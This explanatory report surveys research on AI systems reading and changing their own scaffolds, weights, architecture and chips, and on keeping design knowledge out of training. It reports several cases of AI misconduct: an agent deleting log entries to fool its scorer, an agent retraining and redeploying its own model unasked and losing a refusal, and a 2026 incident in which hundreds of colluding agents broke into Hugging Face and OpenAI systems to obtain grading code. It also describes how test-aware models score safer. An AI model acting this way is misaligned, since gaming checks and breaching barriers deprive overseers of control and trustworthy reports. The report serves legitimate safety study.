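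The team also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases when that adapter was meant to make the model lie or run a scam, though it couldn't say what the adapter did. When the bad behaviour appeared only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. A system that examined itself this way might learn that something was wrong with it without being able to tell what the problem was.

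### What size and tools change

Language models are much larger than the game networks. Astra's size is not public, but Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, tried the MIT prompts on a model with about 27 billion weights. The model recognised three of the games and took 52 minutes on Breakout. It is about 1.6 million times the size of the Breakout network, so at the same speed it would need about 156 years to read its own weights.

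Willison's three successes were also somewhat lucky. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of the four games, and it was right in 50 of 132 attempts. That was still clearly better than its results on shuffled weights, where it was right in 17 of 116 attempts.

Using programs makes a network's size much less of a problem, as it did for the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The MIT researchers gave Astra a Python session and 50 runs of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a network with some 800 million weights, to find out why the network did so badly at maths. Astra found that the network kept getting stuck repeating itself, traced this to a pattern produced in two layers, and subtracted the pattern from 0.016% of the weights. The network's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

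In *Weight-Space Programming*, a review of the MIT experiments, Maier (2026) points out that the edit removed an obstacle and didn't make the model better at maths as such. Astra could hardly improve a different model that rarely got stuck. Even so, Astra had found a specific fault in a network about 46,000 times as large as the one that played Breakout.

Running a network helped Astra most clearly in an experiment on flattery. Astra had to tell which of two language models had learned to agree too readily with its users. From the weights alone, it failed in all four attempts. When it could choose texts and see which earlier words each model drew on while processing them, it was right for all three pairs, though Maier notes that guessing would achieve this one time in eight. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found a similar pattern in many more cases. On problems that depended on unseen data, Astra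 failed 41% of the time when it never ran the network and 20% when it ran it at least once. The two groups of problems differed, so the runs may not explain the whole difference.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested what models can do when they can use programs but cannot run the network. Its ten reading tasks include identifying what a network was trained on and what extra training had taught it. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 on these tasks, Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74 and the weaker DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.47. These are lower bounds, because any run flagged by the monitoring software counted as zero.

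The Claude models did no better than guessing on another set of tasks, where they had to judge whether a small edit could give a network some ability. Such an edit can work only if the network has already learned the ability and something is blocking it, as with the model that kept repeating itself. A system that couldn't tell whether its own weights already contained an ability wouldn't know which improvements it could make with small edits.

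An agent that can read a network's weights and write Python can run the network without permission by doing the multiplications itself. To enforce the ban on running networks, Marasini and colleagues therefore removed the usual software for running models and monitored the arithmetic for sequences that looked like a forward pass. In a test with 29 ways of cheating, the monitoring caught 28 and the sandbox blocked the other. A developer who lets an agent read weights and execute code is very nearly letting it run the network, at least when the network is small enough for the agent's machine.

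## Experiments in which a system can change its own code or weights

In most of those experiments, a model worked on another network. Researchers have also let systems change parts of their own design, often starting with the scaffold because it is ordinary source code that a language model can read and edit.

### Changing the scaffold

In 2023, researchers from Stanford University and Microsoft built the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). They wrote a short program, the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own source code. With GPT-4 as the language model, the rewritten improvers used search methods that programmers already knew, such as carrying several promising versions forward at once, and did better than the original. The improvers got worse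 when the researchers used the weaker GPT-3.5 instead.

Gödel Agent edits itself while running. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it does this by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory without stopping it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure it uses to make edits. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof before each change, but Gödel Agent can try a change and check the result.

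*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and works in rounds:

1. The system picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, because a mediocre agent sometimes has an excellent descendant. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. For example, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

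The language model's weights stayed fixed, and the agents couldn't change the search process that chose the parents and maintained the archive. Even so, one agent interfered with its own assessment. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used a tool. The agent got a perfect score by removing the log entries that the scoring program used to detect false claims. An agent that can edit its own scaffold can also edit any monitoring code in it.

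Several later systems loosen these limits or search more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. Hyperagents, like Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that produces the edits.

*SIA-W* describes a system that first revises its scaffold, then trains its weights on feedback from the task. On LawBench, a test of legal work, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than changing the scaffold alone. A better scaffold can make fuller use of what a network has learned, but there is apparently a lot it can't add.

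None of these results shows the runaway improvement that Good imagined. Wen (2026) reviewed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Wen found no proof that this process reliably speeds up.

### Editing the weights by hand

Most systems that change their own weights do so by training on their own outputs. Training computes a gradient, which shows for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. A standard program then adjusts all the weights to match, so the system doesn't have to choose the individual changes.

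Fan and colleagues ruled this out. Their software refused any code that computed gradients or ran a training program, which left the model to work out its own changes. In the sessions that produced the largest gains, Qwen3.5-27B worked as follows:

1. It received its own graded answers to 256 practice problems in maths, with a count of how many had run out of tokens.
2. On each turn, it wrote a few sentences of explanation and took one action. It could run Python code on the weight files, ask for answers to practice problems, or ask for the network's hidden states on texts of its choice.
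3. It could make 20 requests that involved running the network. (The paper calls each request a forward pass, but one request could produce up to 128 whole answers.)
4. When it had settled on an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit once on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't see. The model then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

A session lasted up to three hours, plus the time for this last test. The software also blocked edits to the tables at the start and end of the network. It blocked edits that only multiplied a whole table by one number too, since these could act like a change in sampling temperature.

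The model judged its edits with a paired test. The edited and unedited networks answered the same problems, starting from the same random seeds, so that a lucky choice of easy problems couldn't favour either of them. For each problem *i*, the test subtracts the share of correct answers without the edit from the share with it. The average of these differences over *m* problems is the estimated effect:

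effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) ÷ m

Fan and colleagues used the same method for the final evaluation, in which each network answered 490 unseen problems eight times, giving 3,920 pairs of answers. In 439 pairs, only the network with the best edit was right, and in 182, only the unedited network was. The net gain of 257 right answers raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%.

These are the first eight sessions:

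| Session | Edit | Decision | Change on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in seven layers | Submitted | +0.5 points (could be chance) |
| 2 | Reversed one pattern in the output of layer 63 and made it four times as strong | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None worth keeping | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Changed one setting in layer 62 | Withdrew after the last test | – |
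| 6 | Changed one setting in nine layers | Withdrew after the last test | – |
| 8 | Raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 points |

In 48 of its 64 layers, Qwen3.5-27B keeps a running summary of earlier text, which fades as new tokens arrive. In the best edit, the model simply raised a setting that, by its own account, makes these summaries fade faster, so that long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

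### What the gain consists of

The edit mainly helped the model finish its answers. Each answer had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. The unedited model ran out of tokens 33.6% of the time, and the edited model 26.1%.

The gain in maths accuracy seems to come almost entirely from the edited model finishing more of its answers. The unedited model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% of all answers right, so about 86% of its finished answers were right. The edited model finished 73.9% and got 63.8% right, which is again about 86%.

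A higher token limit would probably shrink the edited model's advantage. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers were stuck in a loop when they hit the limit. The others that hit it were just long, and some might have reached the right answer with more tokens. The edit would still be useful, since shorter answers take less compute to produce.

The researchers also did much of the preparation. They gave the model its weights, a list of the tables with their sizes, and a ready-made function for weakening a chosen pattern in a layer's output. They told it that the weights were its own and advised it to look at its unfinished answers, find the components responsible, and test changes at several strengths. The result shows what a model can do once it has its weights, but not whether it could have obtained them or would have tried to.

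Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. They emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over these sessions, as each submitted edit replaced the one before. But the software compared each edit with the original model, not with the best version so far, so if the same three edits had arrived in the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% and then 57.8%. The researchers had previously run two sessions with an earlier version of the procedure, and the model submitted nothing in either.

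The main finding holds despite these limits. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, and the model found both edits without training. But five withdrawals in eight sessions suggest that the process often fails to find anything useful, and none of the sessions tested whether an improved model is better at improving itself.

### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues set up earlier sessions for models of four sizes from the same family. These sessions had no final test on hidden problems, so each model could rely only on its own tests.

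| Model | Python runs that failed | Paired tests | Requests for hidden states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 90% | 0 | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | 12% | 17 | 0 | Withdrew its edits |
| 9 billion | 37% | 18 | 1 | Submitted an edit that broke it |
| 27 billion, slow tests | 25% | 5 | 2 | Withdrew its edit |
| 27 billion, faster tests | 12% | 15 | 5 | 57.2% to 58.3% |

The smallest model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights", which contradicted its instructions. This mistake about its own design may have contributed to its failure, but nine in ten of its programs failed, so avoiding the mistake might not have helped much.

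In every test, the unedited version of the 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% to 50% of the problems, while the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had altered 240 tables of weights, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it had already failed, so the tests couldn't reveal that its edit had made it less accurate.

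Fan and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to rewrite their own weights as they get larger. The results give this some support, but each of the smaller models completed only one session on its own weights. The 27-billion-parameter model failed in most of its sessions, so a single failure is weak evidence that a smaller model could never succeed.

In the repair experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged a copy of each model, so the fault was known to exist. They overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the normal weights. The damaged copy of the 27-billion-parameter model solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model did the repair, so the experiment did not test whether a damaged model could repair itself.

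The 27-billion-parameter model compared the largest weight in each table it checked with that table's median weight. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in the damaged table and no more than 162 times the median in any other. The model then wrote a rule that reduced every weight above 15 times the median to that limit. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. On six sets of image problems that the model hadn't used in its tests, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for an undamaged model.

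The model correctly identified the damaged table, but it wrongly treated the damage as widespread and applied its rule to 19 healthy tables as well. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged table, the copy reached 55.0%, 22 percentage points higher than with all of the model's changes.

The fault was also unusually easy to spot. In a trial before the session, noise 60 times the normal spread in the same rows barely affected the model's accuracy, so the researchers had to make the damage extreme before there was anything to repair. A fault that did harm without producing such large numbers would be harder to find this way.

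In these earlier sessions, nothing prevented the model's code from opening other files on the machine, including the undamaged weights. Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found that no model had opened a weight file except through the tools they provided. In the later sessions, they blocked access to the rest of the machine.

### Adding new layers

A system might also change its architecture. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes coding agents that write small programs and insert them into a network as extra layers while the network is still learning. Training then determines how much the network relies on each one.

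In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs of certain sizes. It failed on the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. When an agent added these code layers, accuracy at those sizes rose from 33% to 79%. The layers may have helped where more training hadn't because a program applies the same rule to an input of any size.

The agent in that experiment worked on another network, but doubleAI also let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, act as the agent on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's hidden states, its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. Such competitions have only a few dozen problems each, so the gain amounts to a handful of problems and is much less certain than the result on 490 problems. It does suggest that a model's access to its own design can include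 its architecture as well as its weights.

### Retraining that nobody requested

In all these experiments, someone had asked the system to improve itself or another network. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* in September 2026. The paper reports what happened when the request was an ordinary repair job.

The company set up one open-weight model in two roles. One running copy powered a coding agent. Another powered an application that translated plain English into commands in a database language called kelp. A request to subtract 1.09 from each rating and put the result in a new column, for instance, should have produced:

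```
kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)
```

Irregular had invented the language, and the application initially got none of the test requests right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model.

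The agent identified the model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. Future copies of the agent would load the same model files, so the agent had also replaced the model that would power them.

How often agents proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on their environment. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix of its own. The model's ability also mattered. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

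Fine-tuning was a reasonable engineering choice here, because a model can learn a language it has never seen from examples, and the agent's instructions left the method open. Omohundro expected systems to change themselves because a more capable version would serve their goals better. The agent here only had to treat the model as another component that might need fixing, and it may not have considered that this was its own model.

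Salib argues that an AI would be wary of creating a successor whose goals might differ from its own. Irregular's agent replaced its own model to fix a translation tool, which is some evidence against relying on such caution, at least in current systems. However, Salib's argument applies only if a system recognises that the model it is replacing is its own.

Irregular also showed that a model retrained in this way could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. If an agent trains on customer records, for example, deleting the records or revoking the agent's access to them won't remove the information from the weights. And because every service built on the model uses the same weights, the information could appear in an application that never had permission to read it.

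The company also found that when an agent retrained the model, the model lost a refusal it had learned. This change, too, carried over to every service and agent that used the model. Many behaviours depend on the same weights, so an agent that checks only whether the translations have improved can damage another behaviour without noticing.

A developer might well allow an agent to take each of these steps, since engineers routinely fine-tune models and deploy new versions. Irregular therefore recommends deciding explicitly whether an agent's job includes changing the model, and requiring a separate evaluation and approval before deploying a new version. A rule that only barred the agent from editing its own scaffold would not have covered this case.

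### Understanding and trial and error

Retraining required the least understanding of the network. The training program calculated the changes, so the agent didn't need to know what any weight did. The agent still had to work out how the software fitted together, collect suitable examples and run the training tools.

Language models understand code well enough to edit a scaffold, but they are worse at predicting which edits will help. Although every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read the code it was changing, the system produced many agents and relied on test scores to find the promising ones.

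Editing weights directly took more insight into the network, and a correct diagnosis did not guarantee a useful edit. In the session with slow tests, the 27-billion-parameter model examined its hidden states during an answer that had got stuck and found that they returned to nearly the same values every 32 tokens, which matched the four sentences the answer was repeating. The model then edited ten tables of weights to weaken the pattern that seemed to cause the loop. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked, but it made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, and the model decided to withdraw it.

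In the session with faster tests, the same model started with a mistaken idea about where to intervene. It edited late layers, where finished and unfinished answers differed most, and its tests mostly showed that the edits did harm. It then tried layer 8. There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, took the direction u from one average to the other, and weakened that direction by 5% in two tables:

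new W = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

Here W is a table of weights, and the formula shrinks the part of the layer's output that points along u. This edit came out ahead in three tests in a row and produced the small gain to 58.3%. The model used its understanding to list sensible edits, and the one that worked was found by testing.

The two sessions differed mainly in how long an answer could be. The model had time for only 5 paired tests when answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and 15 when the limit was 4,096. There was only one session of each kind, but the results suggest that a developer who can't keep a system from reading its weights could still restrict it by limiting how often it runs edited versions of them. That would probably slow down improvement by trial and error, but it would do little to prevent damage, since a system can break itself with a single untested edit.

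## What AI systems in use can already reach

In those experiments, researchers decided which files a system could open. Companies that build AI routinely make the same decision, and they often allow access because an agent needs to open the code to help write it.

### Code

The most specific published figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

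The percentage depends heavily on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research checked an earlier claim of 90%. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines at that time, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts.

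Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 80% is training code or serving code, but Claude clearly works on both. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster, the group of linked computers running the jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

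The evidence on serving code comes from a video Anthropic made for investors before its shares went on sale, partly transcribed by Willison (2026). In it, co-founder Tom Brown explains that Anthropic trains and serves Claude on four families of chips, each of which needs its own software. Adding a new family used to take dozens of engineers several months. When Anthropic started using AMD's chips in 2026, its model Mythos got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help. Claude wrote or adapted nearly all of the kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a particular kind of chip.

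Writing good kernels for a network requires knowing the sizes of its tables and the order in which the layers use them. Mythos must therefore have had detailed information about the architecture of some Claude model, although it didn't need to see the weights' values. It is unclear from Brown's remarks whether that model was Mythos itself.

Claude also reads code that people and other agents have written. An automated Claude reviewer looks for faults in proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can be merged. If that codebase includes the training and serving code, some version of Claude sees changes to those parts of the design almost as they happen. Anthropic tried the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

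OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents' working time rather than their share of code. In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. In January, most of their output was research and infrastructure code. That output has grown since, and agents now also do much more troubleshooting and monitoring of runs. They do very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

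Anthropic describes a similar division of work, in which people choose the goals and Claude does much of the rest. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method on a scale from the weak model's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

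Claude's judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But this selection favoured the models. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

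These figures measure how much work agents do on a company's code, but not which files they may open. A developer could give agents access to most of its codebase but not to the few files that contain its best training methods, and the share of AI-written code might hardly change. Companies publish very little about such permissions. OpenAI says it has to balance openness about its research against security and the protection of proprietary information. That's a fair reason, since a list of what its agents can reach would be useful to a thief. But outsiders have to guess from the examples that companies choose to publish, and a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious motive to choose impressive ones.

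### Weights and published designs

Open-weight models usually come with a configuration file and often with a technical report. The serving code may be public too, as vLLM is. Developers publish training code and data less often, though OLMo's developers do.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model and has internet access can download its own weights without breaking into anything. It has to know which model it is, and some models get this wrong. With suitable tools, it can also retrain the weights, as Irregular's agent did.

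Developers of closed models publish much less. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives the sizes of three open-weight models used to test the company's first chip: 120 billion weights for OpenAI's own GPT-OSS, 670 billion for DeepSeek R1 and a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Its only statement about the tests on OpenAI's most advanced models is that the chip's advantage over its competitors was even larger. A model that read this page would learn the size of GPT-OSS but nothing definite about the size of GPT-6 Astra.

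It is less clear what agents inside these companies can do with closed weights. Training jobs normally save copies of the weights as they run, and an agent with access to the cluster might be able to open those copies unless the company has blocked that part of the storage. Anthropic didn't say in its account of the crashing jobs whether Claude could open them.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Fable 5 would give customers less effective help with building advanced language models, including training software and chip design. One reason it gave was that recent models could speed up their own development. Willison reports that the system would not have notified users when this happened. To limit the help, Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, add patterns to the model's hidden states, or use small sets of extra weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic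 withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that the company had left itself free to use its best model for the same work.

The plan would have given Fable 5 a slightly different design for certain requests. Customers wouldn't have known about the change, and the model might not have detected it, since models often fail to detect changes to their own workings.

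### Chips and kernels

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code long before anyone manufactures it, and language models can read and edit that code. An AI system can't rewire a processor once a factory has made it.

Google was using AI in chip design before language models were good enough to help. Its specialised program AlphaChip arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip's layouts have been used in every generation of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, since 2020.

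Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a more general system that can work on any problem whose solutions a computer can score:

1. The system builds a prompt from programs it has already tried.
2. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to them.
3. Automatic tests run each new program and score it.
4. The scored programs go into a database, which supplies material for the next prompts.

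Google used it on several parts of the machinery that trains and runs Gemini.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity on average |
| A kernel that multiplies large tables of numbers in Gemini | Runs 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| An implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention mechanism | Runs up to 32.5% faster |
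| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU | Has fewer unnecessary bits |

AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini models, the kind it runs on, but the effect was small. A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes in 1 ÷ 1.23, or about 81%, of the original time, which saves 19%. Since this reduced total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To speed up training much more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts as well.

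By 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes one of the system's circuit designs as counterintuitive but efficient, and calls it an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a trial version for cloud customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026.

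OpenAI's models suggested changes to the arithmetic circuits of Jalapeño, the company's chip for running finished models. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) that one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced circuit area by about 13% in the units that process lists of numbers and about 10% in those that multiply tables. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes.

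OpenAI's models then worked on parts of AMD's leading graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has put some of the changes into designs that it recently sent for manufacture.

The time the models saved is harder to determine, because nobody has published an estimate of how long the project would have taken without AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, and partly credits its models. ServeTheHome (2026) counts those nine months from the first circuit code, by which time engineers have normally settled a chip's general plan. Jon Peddie Research's *OpenAI's Jalapeño update* puts the time to tape-out at roughly 16 months, evidently counting from an earlier point. Either would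 be fast for a company's first chip, but some of that speed may have come from Broadcom, an experienced chip company that helped turn the design into silicon.

OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip so that AI could program it easily. Agents running GPT-6 Astra helped engineers adapt three open-weight models to the chip within two months. For some parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the ones human experts wrote.

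Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic & OpenAI Use AI to Design AI Chips*, relays a report that Anthropic's new 15-person chip team uses Claude for its designs, and notes that Google's TPU teams get early access to new Gemini models. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reported that OpenAI is working with Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, on a model that can operate Synopsys's tools. These models are still far from being able to design a whole chip on their own. In October 2026, the best score on a chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents was 16.6%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

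A model that improves a multiplier has to read that circuit, but it may never see the rest of the chip. It doesn't need to understand the hardware in general either, because automatic checks can show whether the new circuit gives the right answers and takes up less space. There are documented cases of AI systems reading and changing parts of the hardware that models run on, but the engineers may still be the only ones who know the complete design.

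### Why models know their predecessors better

A developer normally gathers most of a model's training text before training begins, but can report on the finished model only after training and testing it. The training text therefore does not include the model's own technical report or anything that users and journalists later write about the model.

Anthropic, for example, published a 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released the models in June 2026. The card describes tests on models that already existed, so those models can't have learned its contents in their main training, but their successors can.

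A model that has only its training data to rely on will know more about its predecessors than about itself. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. Such knowledge is more misleading the more has changed between versions. If Qwen3.6-27B had learned only about Qwen3.5-27B and assumed that it had the same design, it would get its number of layers right, because that didn't change. The same assumption would fail badly after a change of architecture. For closed models, the predecessor's published report may not give the number of layers at all.

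Developers can give a model information about itself by adding a description of it late in training or putting one in its instructions. A model with a search tool can also find the developer's report about it as soon as the report is public.

The gap also doesn't apply to an agent that can open the files. Training code has to exist before a training run starts, so a finished model working at the company that built it could read that code if it had permission. Its weights stay the same while it works, so it would forget what it read when the session ended unless it had saved notes or the developer later trained on a record of the work. Mythos may have learned a great deal about a Claude model's architecture while writing kernels for AMD's chips, but a new conversation with Mythos would start without that knowledge.

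Hardware has a similar delay. The models that helped design the Jalapeño chip couldn't run on it then, because it didn't exist yet. OpenAI says the models it serves to users help improve the infrastructure for future models. Much of the work AI systems now do on AI designs benefits a later system, which is closer to Good's machine designing a better machine than to a seed AI rewriting itself.

### The July 2026 incident

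In all of these cases, someone had given the AI system its access. But in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' actions. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the program that scored their test worked, rather than stealing the answers.

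Some agents later got into OpenAI's own systems, according to a company account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, *AI #195* (2026). On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The next day, OpenAI shut down the service on which it ran training, and later brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

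Grading code is part of the software around a model, and developers use similar code in training to decide which answers to reward. A system that can read this code can aim for a high score without doing the task properly. If it can also change the code during training, it can influence its own weights without opening the weight files.

The incident supports Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will treat barriers as problems to solve. It gives less support to his explanation that they would do so to study and improve themselves, because the agents in METR's investigation seemed to be looking for how their work would be graded. A developer can't assume that its source code is safe because its models show no interest in self-improvement. Trying to pass a test can lead a model to some of the same computers as trying to improve itself.

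OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company was watching its agents less closely in research than in its products, although one would expect the research computers to hold training code and unreleased models.

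The outside researchers focused on 7 to 13 July, within a period that OpenAI had set, and their assignment did not cover the break-in at OpenAI itself. They could confirm that agents had worked together to get around barriers, but not what else those agents could have opened on the company's research computers.

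## Leaving design knowledge out of training and prompts

A developer could try to stop a system from learning about its design. A system that had never read about weight files would be less likely to go looking for them. If it also didn't know how its developer tests models, it would have a harder time behaving well only during tests.

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), a blog post, makes the most direct proposal for leaving this knowledge out of training. It argues that a system with harmful goals could hide them from its developers only if it knew that it was a model in training, how training changes it, roughly what architecture it has, and how people look for deception. Most of this information is in public text, so the post recommends leaving out machine learning research papers and the main internet forums on AI safety. The post's guess is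 that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether such a filter leaves a model without knowledge of its own design. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained one model with 6.9 billion weights on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Their filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "transformer", "LLM" or the name of an AI company, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

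The filtered model did almost as well on general tests, averaging 48% against the unfiltered model's 49%. When asked what an AI should do in various dilemmas, it chose the option that went against its developers' interests 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. But Tice and colleagues didn't test what either model knew about neural networks, and they meant to leave basic knowledge of AI in place. They have released their models, so other researchers could ask both models how a transformer works.

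Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, added knowledge instead of removing it. They fine-tuned three models on invented documents describing common features of AI safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder names and unusually generous access to other systems. In one test of AI agents, the share of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron and from 37.0% to 8.8% for Qwen3. The third model also improved, but it did so just as much after training on random web pages.

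Deckenbach and colleagues think the models had learned to react to signs that they were being tested, and they recommend filtering out documents about how tests work. The documents may also have made the models behave better in general, and a test can't rule this out. Still, a developer has good reason to withhold this knowledge if it makes safety scores unreliable.

### Filtering before pretraining

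The best evidence that filtering can keep knowledge out of a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models with 6.9 billion weights from learning facts related to biological weapons. The full filter works like this:

1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject.
2. A program searches the training text for these terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in.
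3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The program removes documents that score above a threshold and puts other text in their place.
5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the result.

The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. On the harder of two sets of questions about the removed subject, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably decline.

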